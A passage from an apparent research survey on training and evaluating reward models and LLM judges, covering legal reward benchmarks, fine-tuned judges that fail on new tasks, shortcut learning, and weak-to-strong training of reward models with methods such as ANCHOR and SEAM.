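Six of the seven reward models beat their base models. Most of the gains are only 2 to 4 points, and any one of these could be sampling error, but together they suggest that general preference training helps a little on legal text. The smallest model gained 15 points, which may be partly because a model that scores each answer separately can't have position bias. General preference training didn't make up for the advantage of a much larger model.

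Legal training alone doesn't produce a good judge either. LegalOne, an 8-billion-parameter legal language model, scored 83.5% on the knowledge pairs but only 54.8% on the writing pairs.

To check whether the test predicts usefulness, the researchers had ten of these judges pick the best of four answers by a small Qwen3 model. They used 50 questions from each of two Chinese legal benchmarks, LawBench and LexEval. The judges ranked almost the same on LegalRewardBench as they did by the quality of the answers they picked (rank correlation 0.98). But the gains from selection were small. A single answer without selection scored 51.0, while Claude Opus 4.5's picks scored 54.3 and the older Skywork model's picks scored 50.9. LawBench also supplied 182 of the pairs in LegalRewardBench, so the two are not fully independent, but the results on LexEval, which isn't among the listed sources, follow nearly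 the same order.

### Training on 39,000 legal pairs

Huang and colleagues built their training data from judicial exam questions and a smaller set of legal tasks called LegalDelta, removing questions that closely resembled those in the test. Two models together wrote six answers to each question. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with the reference and graded it from 1 to 10, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest for each question. This gave about 33,000 pairs from exams and 6,000 from LegalDelta.

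They trained two base models both as score-only reward models, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and as generative reward models, using rewards for correct verdicts.

| Judge | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Score only, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Score only, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |
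| Prompted with the reference answer, no training | 82.3% | 71.1% |

The paper concludes that training brings "limited and inconsistent gains". This describes the Qwen3 results well, since the generative model trained on all the pairs gained 3 points over prompting, while the score-only model lost almost 3. But it doesn't fit Qwen2.5, where the score-only model gained about 7 points and the generative one 5. That score-only model also did slightly better than prompting with the reference answer, though the difference is within sampling error.

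The two score-only models trained on all the pairs finished within half a point of each other, although their base models had started 10 points apart. So whether the same training looks like a success depends mainly on how good a judge the base model already was. A developer starting from a recent model should expect results more like those for Qwen3.

The training data may also have limited what the models could learn. Skywork's reward model, built on the same Qwen3 base, scored 78.1% after training on general preferences, 5 points more than the score-only model trained on legal pairs. The legal pairs match only the best answer with the worst, so they leave out comparisons between two decent answers. Most of the training questions also come from exams, while the test includes tasks such as summarising judgments and removing sensitive information. Yet the generative Qwen3 model improved most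 on understanding, from 68.9% to 76.1%, and fell by 2 points on knowledge, so it seems to have learned to compare answers more carefully without learning more law.

A separate project, *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), also found little advantage in legal training data over general preferences. It trained three reward models based on Qwen3-8B, one each for style, legal content and reasoning. Their labels came from scores on detailed criteria. For style, a program compared each answer's vocabulary and sentence structure with those of real Chinese judgments. For content, a language model checked the people, facts, statutes and outcome without seeing a reference answer.

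| Test | No selection | Legal reward model | Skywork on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style: gold text against a machine-written one | 50.0 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| Content: score of the answer picked from five | 49.6 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| Reasoning: score of the answer picked from five | 45.4 | 50.5 | 50.2 |

The legal models' results are respectable given that they were trained on far less data than Skywork's. But a developer who already has a good general reward model would gain little from them, except perhaps on style. Even on style, the program that compared texts with real judgments scored 79.0 without a trained reward model.

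Neither group tested its legal reward models on non-legal text, so these experiments provide evidence about transfer into law but not out of it. Huang and colleagues warn that training can damage a model's general ability, but they didn't measure whether their own training did. The concern goes back to earlier work that described fine-tuned judges as narrow classifiers.

### Giving the judge the reference answer

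Huang and colleagues tested seven judges, and putting the reference answer in the prompt raised the accuracy of each by 3 to 8 percentage points. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters rose from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 without the reference. With the reference, Claude rose to 91.8%.

These gains come partly from the test's design, because the annotators used the same references to write the rubrics behind the labels. In the sentencing example, a judge given the answer of 16 months only has to determine that 18 is closer than 30. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the decision tasks rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. On writing tasks, which have many acceptable answers, the seven judges' changes ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 6 and averaged close to zero.

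The benefit comes from the information in the reference, since asking judges to write their own rubric first didn't help consistently. Four of five judges changed by about a point or less, and the fifth, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, lost 9 points. The researchers think model-written rubrics are too generic, with criteria such as clarity that miss the legal issue.

References help outside law too, and a strong model can write them. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences, with references written by GPT-4o. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% with a basic prompt to 79.1% with a reference and detailed instructions for using it, such as checking facts against it and marking down extra material. Most of the gain depended on these instructions, since adding a reference to the basic prompt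 without them gave only 74.0%. Weak judges benefited most. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 77.5% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but only from 85.2% to 85.9% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

Shi and colleagues then had the small Llama model judge its own answers using references, and trained it on the resulting pairs. It scored 73.1 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, compared with 67.5 when it judged without references and 73.9 when the trained reward model ArmoRM judged the answers instead. Developers may therefore not need to train a reward model for prompts that have good references.

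However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges of factual answers often do not follow the reference when it conflicts with what they learned in training. This could be a serious problem in law, where a statute may change after the judge's training data was collected. A judge can also reward text that merely sounds legal. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, checks for this by having its judges grade three controls alongside the essays under test: the case's own reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A reliable judge should give high marks only to the first.

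References also exist only for questions that someone has already answered, so they are useful for training and testing a model but not for choosing between two drafts of advice on a new case. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) scores answers without a reference. It splits each answer into self-contained pieces of information, checks whether each piece is correct and relevant, and looks for important omissions. Its scores matched those of legal experts significantly better than earlier automatic methods did.

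### Grounding and abstention

Legal assistants often work from passages that a search system retrieves for each question. They should base their answers on those passages and decline to answer if the passages don't contain what is needed. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained reward models to judge whether they do. Their benchmark, LegalRewardBench, is unrelated to the Chinese benchmark of the same name.

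The researchers gave four language models 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Each question came with ten passages, with or without the one that supports the answer. When the supporting passage was there, an attempted answer ranked above a refusal, and two attempts were ranked by whether they were faithful to the passages, correct and complete. When it was missing, a refusal ranked above any attempt. This gave 1,220 pairs, and in 78% of them the ranking depends on whether the model should have answered. Language models made these judgements, and no legal expert checked them.

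The researchers then trained models by direct preference optimisation and scored each response by the probability the trained model gave it. The table shows the results for Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on the legal test |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| 1,600 general pairs on using retrieved text | 67.6% |
| 940 legal pairs | 61.9% |
| Both | 66.0% |
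| 940 legal pairs, rewritten to balance length | 81.8% |
| General pairs and rewritten legal pairs | 84.9% |

The general pairs, which contain no law, helped more than the original legal ones. Checking an answer against a passage is apparently much the same task in any subject. The legal pairs also had a severe length imbalance. When the passages contained the answer, the chosen attempts to answer averaged 94 tokens and the rejected refusals averaged 11. When they didn't, the chosen refusals averaged 12 tokens and the rejected attempts averaged 104.

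To correct this, Franzone and colleagues had Ministral rewrite the short responses in both the training and the test pairs. The large gains that followed are hard to interpret. Ministral turned correct short refusals into longer refusals, and incorrect ones into invented answers. Any refusal in the rewritten pairs is therefore the chosen response, and a model that favoured every refusal would do well without reading the passages. Because Ministral rewrote both sets, its style could also help a model identify the right response.

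The general test pairs, which weren't rewritten, are better evidence. After training on both kinds of data, Ministral's accuracy rose from 30% to 78% on question-answering pairs where refusing was correct, and from 74% to 93% on those where answering was correct. But the training data included general pairs from the same benchmark, so these results don't test transfer. The paper doesn't report how a model trained only on the legal pairs did on general text.

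The researchers also tested transfer to US law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, Ministral's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it almost always preferred "yes". Afterwards, it was right on 60.7% of the questions whose answer is yes and 74.2% of those whose answer is no. These figures imply that about 72% of the answers are no. A model that always preferred "yes" would then have scored about 28%, so the reported starting score of 54.2% is doubtful. The average of the accuracies on the two kinds of question, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each, rose from 50.2% to 67.4%.

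Two larger Qwen models gained only 2 to 3 points on the same questions. On 117 US bar exam questions, Ministral gained 4 points, or five questions, and the Qwen models gained less than one point. The paper describes the training data as primarily Victorian criminal law, but 1,600 of the 2,540 pairs were general. Without US results for a model trained only on the general pairs, we can't tell whether the legal pairs caused the improvement on housing law.

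## Fine-tuned judges that fail on new tasks, and judges trained to read the criteria

The judges trained on citations and on legal exam answers each learned to apply one standard. A user who wants a different standard can describe it in the prompt, but this works only if the judge still follows instructions. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuned judges largely stop following them. They say that training on a single evaluation task turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", which can do little except sort inputs like those in its training data.

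### Four judges from 2023 on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues tested four open judges, all from 2023. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained JudgeLM on 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's choices between two answers. Auto-J was trained both to choose between two answers and to grade a single one. Prometheus only grades single answers, using criteria in its prompt. Each judge came with its own test, and they ran every judge on all four tests. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, except in the last column, which gives the correlation with the reference grades.

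| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| Prometheus, grading each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

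Most of Prometheus's drop in accuracy came from the change in format. When it had to choose between two answers, it was right less often than random guessing among the three possible verdicts (a win for either answer, or a tie), probably because it often failed to give a usable verdict. It did much better when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades.

The judges transferred fairly well between tests with the same format. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat PandaLM by 3 points. Auto-J, the only judge trained on both formats, also did best on Prometheus's test among the three judges other than Prometheus. But Auto-J is nearly twice the size of JudgeLM and PandaLM, so training on both formats may not be why it did better.

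### New criteria and polished wrong answers

Huang and colleagues tested whether Auto-J and Prometheus use the instructions in their prompts by comparing each judge's usual prompt with versions adapted to one quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity. Prometheus's training data contained thousands of different criteria, but the adapted prompts made it slightly worse on all four datasets tested. They also made Auto-J slightly worse on four of five datasets, but raised its accuracy on the fifth, a safety dataset, from 71.8% to 86.9%. Huang and colleagues describe the results as roughly the same with either prompt, but the 15-point gain suggests that Auto-J could use a new criterion in at least one case.

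Other changes to the prompt didn't help either. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept their usual output format. Adding examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. But examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause of the drop.

The judges did worst on LLMBar, whose four adversarial sets pair an answer that follows the user's instruction with a more polished one that doesn't. The judges scored between 17% and 47% on these sets, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges picked the more polished answer more often than chance. In most chatbot data, polish predicts which answer is labeled as better.

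### A plain classifier trained on the same labels

The researchers then trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, which wrote its verdicts as text. The second was Vicuna with a classification layer instead of text output. The third was DeBERTa, an encoder about a twentieth of Vicuna's size. On JudgeLM's test, they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. Their verdicts also resembled one another much more than they resembled GPT-4's. On Prometheus's test, their grades correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. DeBERTa did clearly worse only on Auto-J's test, where many texts exceed its 512-token limit.

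This is good evidence that a judge can do well on a test built like its training data without any general ability to follow instructions. The experiments didn't test the base models before fine-tuning, so they don't show that fine-tuning removed this ability. Zhu and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of their test questions, so these early models may have had little judging ability to lose.

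Huang and colleagues still see a use for fine-tuned judges. They measured how confident JudgeLM was in each verdict, relative to its base model, and sent the less confident half to GPT-4. JudgeLM's average over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, at half the cost of using GPT-4 for everything. A narrow judge can therefore save money if it is less confident on cases outside its range.

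### JudgeLM's own evidence of transfer

Zhu and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion. Without training on PandaLM's data, the 33-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM scored 75.2% on PandaLM's test, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Both sets of results can be right, because Huang and colleagues tested the smallest JudgeLM, which scored only 65.1% in the same comparison, so transfer improved with size. The GPT-4 figure also came from an earlier version. The November 2023 version scored 75.8% in the later study, which removes JudgeLM's lead.

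The PandaLM test was also less new to JudgeLM than it seems. Zhu and colleagues count 49% of its tasks as unseen because they fall into categories missing from JudgeLM's own test, such as factual questions, summaries and explanations. But those are types of request, while many of JudgeLM's categories are subjects, such as history and science, so a factual question about history could fit either list.

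JudgeLM did well on some tests further from its training data. It was about as accurate as GPT-4 at detecting toxic messages, and it agreed with people on 91.7% of answers to questions about images, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4 without examples. For the image questions, the judge received the correct answer as text, so it mainly had to compare two answers. On RewardBench, the smallest JudgeLM scored 78.5% overall but only 56.1% on the hard chat pairs, which fits its poor results on LLMBar.

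Zhu and colleagues also found that a judge trained without reference answers became less accurate when they added one to the prompt, falling from 75.9% to 73.1%, even though a reference is extra information. They fixed this by varying the training prompts. When only some of the training examples included references, the judge scored 76.9% without a reference and 80.4% with one.

### Stronger base models can still learn shortcuts

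Developers now start from far better models than they did in 2023, and many train judges by rewarding correct verdicts instead of having them imitate GPT-4. The results for JudgeLM and the others are therefore a poor guide to how a current judge would score, but the underlying problem remains.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B to find the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. The benchmark's developers had inserted the errors, and in nearly every run the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the faulty step. The trained judges scored at least 99.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error itself, the smaller judge lost 98 and 99 percentage points in two training runs, and the larger one lost 36 and 31. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen3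 model lost only 4.5 points.

The larger judge still found well over half of the errors after this change, but that may be due to another shortcut. A simple word-count classifier that looked at each step separately had found every error before the change and lost only 9 points after it. Few datasets of stories or legal answers contain a shortcut this reliable, but the experiment shows that a stronger base model doesn't stop a judge from learning one.

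A judge can also lose accuracy when the answers come from newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on correct and incorrect answers by older models, then tested them on answers by newer ones. On mathematics, accuracy fell for all three base models and all three training methods. Part of the fall may be because better models make subtler mistakes. But retraining on the newer answers consistently helped, so the old training data was also a cause. The judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training.

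### Training on many criteria at once

A developer can try to prevent this narrowness by varying the criteria across training examples. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on about 59,000 examples. In some, the model judged whether a paper's related-work section was coherent or placed the paper properly among earlier research, answering yes or no. In most, it rated how useful a peer reviewer's comment was, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained the criterion, the scale and an example for each possible score.

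The reviewer data scores each comment on several qualities, so a comment may deserve a 5 for how specific it is about the passage it criticises and a 2 for how well it tells the authors what to do. This is valuable because a judge that ignored the criterion would get at least one of these scores wrong.

Training used group relative policy optimisation in two stages. In the first stage, the model wrote its reasoning and a score, and received a reward of 1.5 if the score was correct or 0.5 if it was wrong but within the scale. In the second stage, the researchers removed the score, asked the model to reread the criteria and had it score the text again. The reward was 1 for correcting a wrong score, 0.5 for keeping a correct one, -0.5 if the score was still wrong and -1 for changing a correct score to a wrong one. The table shows accuracies in per cent.

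| Task | Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | After the first stage | After both stages | Qwen3 8B, untrained | GPT-5.2, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related-work sections (in training) | 76 | 83 | 83 | 78 | 83 |
| Reviewers' comments (in training) | 49 | 71 | 69 | 57 | 59 |
| Revised paragraphs (held out) | 73 | 78 | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| Novelty verdicts (held out) | 71 | 61 | 74 | 58 | 74 |

The revision task gives the best evidence of transfer. The judge decides whether a rewritten paragraph follows an instruction and whether it improves on the original. Training raised the judge's score 5 points above the base model's over 6,184 judgements, which is well beyond sampling error, and most of the gain came from the improvement question. But Qwen3, a newer model of similar size, did better without any training.

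The novelty result is much weaker. The judge reads two assessments of a paper and decides whether they agree on its novelty. The untrained model scored 71%, which fell to 61% after the first training stage and rose to 74% after the second. Şahinuç and colleagues present that rise as a benefit of the second stage, but most of it only recovered the accuracy lost in the first. There are also only 76 pairs, and the assessments agree in 56 of them, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 74% too.

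They also trained a version on the reviewer data with two qualities left out: whether a comment tells the authors what to do, and whether it is specific about what it criticises. This version still beat every untrained model on the first quality and all but three on the second. It had less distance to transfer, because the comments, the scale and the source of the labels stayed the same. It may have learned how those labellers use a five-point scale.

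### Do judges follow the criteria they are given?

Every model in that comparison received the criteria, so the results don't show how much the criteria contributed. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), however, criteria derived from preference data raised the accuracy of an untrained Qwen3 8B on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a judge's verdict may still mislead if the criteria omit an important requirement.

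Better accuracy doesn't prove that a judge follows its criteria, however. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) points out that most evaluations use standards a language model would apply anyway, such as clarity. A judge can then give the right verdict without using the criteria it was given. The useful test is whether it follows a criterion that conflicts with its default standards, and Şahinuç and colleagues didn't include one. They could have reversed the scale or asked for the less specific of two comments.

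### Solving the problem before judging the answers

A judge may also fail because it doesn't apply its own ability to solve the problem. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that Qwen2.5 7B misjudged answers to 37.3% of the questions it could solve correctly. Guessing would misjudge 50%, so being able to solve a problem helped surprisingly little. With the correct answer in the prompt, the models they tested judged about 95% of pairs correctly.

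The Solve-to-Judge (S2J) method has the judge write its own solution before giving a verdict. The judge receives a reward of 0.5 for a correct solution and 0.5 for a correct verdict. For requests without a single right answer, a Skywork reward model scores the judge's solution and the two answers being judged. The solution is rewarded if its score is closer to the better answer's score than to the worse one's. The solution reward does not apply when Skywork ranks the two answers wrongly.

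The full training data had 20,000 pairs from mathematics, general knowledge questions and human preferences. The table compares several versions on checkable answers and Chatbot Arena votes, both from the PPE benchmark.

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Checkable answers | Arena votes | Solved but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Both rewards, mathematics only | 62.8% | 54.7% | 20.9% |
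| Both rewards, with knowledge questions added | 63.1% | 59.8% | 21.0% |
| Both rewards, with human preferences added | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |
| Verdict reward only, all data | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| Solution reward only, all data | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |

Training on mathematics alone led the judge to use its own solutions, which made it more accurate on checkable questions in general. But it also lowered the judge's agreement with Arena visitors by almost 6 points. The judge may have learned to look only for errors, which is too narrow a standard when both answers are acceptable. Adding human preferences to the training data raised agreement above its original level without reducing accuracy on checkable questions.

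Rewarding solutions as well as verdicts helped more on checkable answers (3 points) than on Arena votes (1.6 points). The 1.6-point gain is small for a test that used at most 512 pairs from each subset. On the preference data, Skywork's scores decide which solutions earn a reward, so Sun and colleagues' claim that their judge improves without learning from a stronger model is not quite true there.

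### How much of a judge's range comes from its base model

Both of these projects started from Qwen2.5 7B, whose accuracy as a judge varies unusually widely between subjects. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models that had not been trained specifically as judges. Each model read a question, the correct answer and a student model's solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. When limited to a one-word verdict, Qwen2.5 7B was right 95.9% of the time on mathematics but 58.7% on general reasoning, a gap of 37 points. For Phi-4 and the Qwen3 models, the gap was about 10 points.

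The judges were given the correct answer, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the gap. When Qwen2.5 7B could use up to 8,192 tokens to reason, its overall accuracy on the eight benchmarks rose from 77.5% to 86.6%. It was already close to its limit on mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from other subjects. Judge training seems to broaden what this model can judge well, and some of that effect may therefore come from getting it to reason before it answers.

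The same kind of training can have opposite effects on different models. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of RM-R1, a judge trained on about 73,000 preference pairs. The version based on Qwen2.5 matched 65.2% of Arena votes, up from 60.4% for its base model. The version based on a DeepSeek reasoning model matched 53.5%, down from 59.8%. The training procedures weren't identical, but a developer who tested only one version would have wrongly predicted the effect of training on the other.

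A model that judges right-or-wrong questions well may still judge quality poorly. Phi-4 ranked first of the 16 models on correctness but ninth at scoring MT-Bench conversations, where its scores correlated at only 0.21 with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, reached 0.57. The test used only 80 conversations, and the reference scores came from other language models, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

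Laddha and colleagues also varied the judges' instructions. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient and give partial credit lowered its accuracy by 10 points, while none of six personas changed Qwen3 14B's accuracy by more than 0.2 points. They count this stability as robustness, which is reasonable when the correct answer is fixed. But a user who wanted a more lenient standard would get almost the same verdicts as before.

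### Narrow and broad training compared

The broader judges learned from prompts whose differences affected the correct verdict. Adding references to some of JudgeLM's prompts let it work with or without them, and mixing preference data with mathematics kept S2J from losing accuracy on chat. The scientific judge had to give the same comment different scores under different criteria. A judge trained only to predict citations, or to compare legal answers in one fixed way, can do well in training without using its instructions.

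Prometheus is the main counterexample, since it was trained on thousands of criteria but didn't learn to apply a new one outside its own test. It had a much weaker base model and learned only one format, and either could be the cause. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train the same recent model on equal numbers of labels, once with a fixed criterion and once with varied ones, and test both versions on a distant kind of text. None of these projects did this. Şahinuç and colleagues tested their judge only on writing about science, so it is unknown whether it could apply written criteria to a short story or a legal answer.

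## Labels from a weaker model, tested across preference datasets

Developers with few labels can train a small model on them and have it label more pairs for a larger one. The larger model may then become a better judge than the small one, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. They study it partly as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues tested whether reward models trained this way also work on other preference datasets. All six datasets consist of answers to chatbot users, so the genre hardly changes from one to another.

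### A small teacher and a large student

Three of the datasets record which answer is more helpful: Anthropic Helpful (part of HH-RLHF), HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. The other three record which is less harmful: Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. Datasets in the same category still differ a great deal. Chosen answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People labelled both of these datasets, while GPT-4 graded UltraFeedback.

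The researchers split each dataset's training pairs in half. They trained a small reward model, the teacher, on the original labels of one half. The teacher then gave each pair in the other half a probability q that the first answer is better. A large model, the student, learned only from these probabilities. If the student's own probability is p, its loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

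which is lowest when p equals q. Finally, they tested both models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and, without further training, on the other two datasets in its category. They did this with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion.

The gain at home is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset they learned from. The gain away is the same difference on another dataset. The net transfer score subtracts any loss at home from the gain away:

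$$\text{net} = \text{gain away} - \max(0,\ \text{teacher at home} - \text{student at home}).$$

The table gives accuracies in per cent for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Student, plain training | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Student, extra reward for confidence | 71.91 | 61.02 | 71.53 |
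| Student, SEAM labels | 58.36 | 62.91 | 70.14 |
| Student, anchored | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Large model, original labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

The plain student gained 1.71 points in-domain (75.74 − 74.03), 1.46 on Anthropic Helpful and 4.80 on UltraFeedback. Because it lost nothing in-domain, its net scores on the other two datasets equal its gains there. The student with SEAM labels gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 in-domain, for a net score of −5.72.

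### Whether the gains travelled

Le and colleagues conclude that good results on the dataset a model was trained on can hide failure on other datasets, and some of their results fit this. The plain Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 3.1 points on that dataset and none on RAIL. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback gained 1.7 points on UltraFeedback and 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful.

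These cases are not typical, however. Across all the datasets and both model families, plain students gained an average of 1.2 points on the dataset they were trained on and 2.4 on other datasets, and they beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets. Many of the individual gains are within sampling error, but the overall pattern is clear. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests a reason. It proves, for an idealised model, that a strong student can learn a task from weak labels while keeping knowledge of other tasks that it gained in pretraining and its teacher never had.

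Students can do much worse when the teacher has to label unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested image classifiers whose teachers had learned from clean images. The students did worse than their teachers on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. Le and colleagues' teachers, by contrast, labelled only pairs from the dataset they had learned from.

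The larger problem in Le and colleagues' results is that accuracy drops between datasets even with good labels. A large model trained on one dataset's original labels scored on average 5.2 points lower on another dataset than a large model trained on that other dataset. Plain students trained on the teacher's labels instead of the original ones scored only another 1.2 points lower, so more than four fifths of the combined shortfall came from the change of dataset. The loss from changing datasets averaged 8.4 points between the helpfulness datasets but only 2.0 between the harmlessness ones.

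Training on the target dataset wasn't always best. On PKU-SafeRLHF, large models trained on RAIL's original labels scored 95% to 96%, while those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 88% to 89%. The lower scores probably come from the training pairs or from how the models learned from them, since a model couldn't match 96% of the test labels if those labels were very noisy.

Earlier studies took the gap in performance between the teacher and the large model trained on the original labels, and measured weak-to-strong training by the share of that gap the student closes. This measure is unreliable when the gap is small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the gap for Qwen was only 0.08 points, so a student that gained 1.23 points closed 1,538% of it.

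### SEAM's trade-off

*Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAM, which changes how the teacher labels the pairs. The pretrained large model first writes a small decision tree of principles for each pair. The teacher then picks the most informative parts of the tree and uses them to label the pair, so the label draws on the large model's knowledge but the teacher still chooses it.

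SEAM's labels led to good transfer from HelpSteer3 but poor accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself. The principles come from a model that hasn't learned HelpSteer3's standards, so the labels probably reflect those standards less. But the transfer benefit wasn't reliable. SEAM students beat their teachers in only 13 of the 24 tests on other datasets, and did worse than their teachers on the dataset they were trained on in 10 of 12 settings.

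### Anchoring the student's representations

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls a model's internal representations towards features that matter only there. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, penalises this movement. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained large model and compare its final-layer representation of each token in an answer, $h_t^{\text{pre}}$, with the student's, $h_t$. For an answer of T tokens and representations with d numbers, the distance is

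$$D = \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-h_t^{\text{pre}}\rVert^2.$$

The full loss for a pair adds the distances for its two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}+\lambda\,(D_1+D_2),\qquad \lambda=10^{-4}.$$

The frozen copy adds about 14% to the training time and isn't needed afterwards. An earlier paper, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), had a similar aim. It trains the scoring layer and the original text-generating layer together, so the representations they share must stay useful for generating text.

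ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the plain, confidence and SEAM methods. This total overstates its advantage because it counts the gain on other datasets and the net score separately even when they are equal. A few of the harmlessness figures also don't match the paper's full accuracies. By accuracy alone, ANCHOR was best in most of the tests on the dataset it was trained on, but in only 11 of the 24 tests on other datasets.

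The method improved on plain training by about 1 point on average, both on the dataset used for training and on other datasets. Almost half of the total improvement on other datasets came from the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, where the researchers also chose λ. The smallest of the three values they tried worked best, so even weaker anchoring might do better.

Simpler restraints on training also helped in that setting. Plain training gained an average of 3.1 points on the two other datasets, compared with 5.0 for stopping early, 6.6 for keeping the model's weights near their starting values, and 8.1 for ANCHOR. However, stopping early didn't help Qwen.

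Some evidence suggests that ANCHOR keeps useful information in the representations. The researchers froze the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier to their representations, using HelpSteer3's original labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the classifier scored 60.0% with ANCHOR's representations and 55.1% with the plain student's. ANCHOR also improved best-of-N selection. Among Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored student picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the plain student.

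ANCHOR failed with Qwen when the source was HelpSteer3 and the target was Anthropic Helpful. The teacher scored 59.4%, the anchored student 56.8%, and even the large model with original labels only 58.4%. Stronger anchoring lowered the student's score further. SEAM's student reached 67.6%. The main obstacle was therefore probably HelpSteer3's labels, which seem to reflect standards that don't suit Anthropic Helpful. Keeping the representations in place can't correct that mismatch.

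The net transfer score does not reflect this result. SEAM's score (−3.4) is lower than ANCHOR's (−2.6), although SEAM's student was almost 11 points more accurate on the target. A developer who will use a model only on new material should look at its accuracy on that material and ignore any accuracy it lost on its original domain.

### Scores from a scoring layer or from token probabilities

The way a reward model computes its score also affects what it learns from a dataset. A reward model with the usual scoring layer is called explicit. A language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no such layer, but it still implies a score for any answer y to a prompt x:

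$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here π is the probability the trained model gives to the answer, π_start is the probability the model gave it before training, and β is a constant. The more training has raised the answer's probability, the higher the score. A model used this way is called an implicit reward model.

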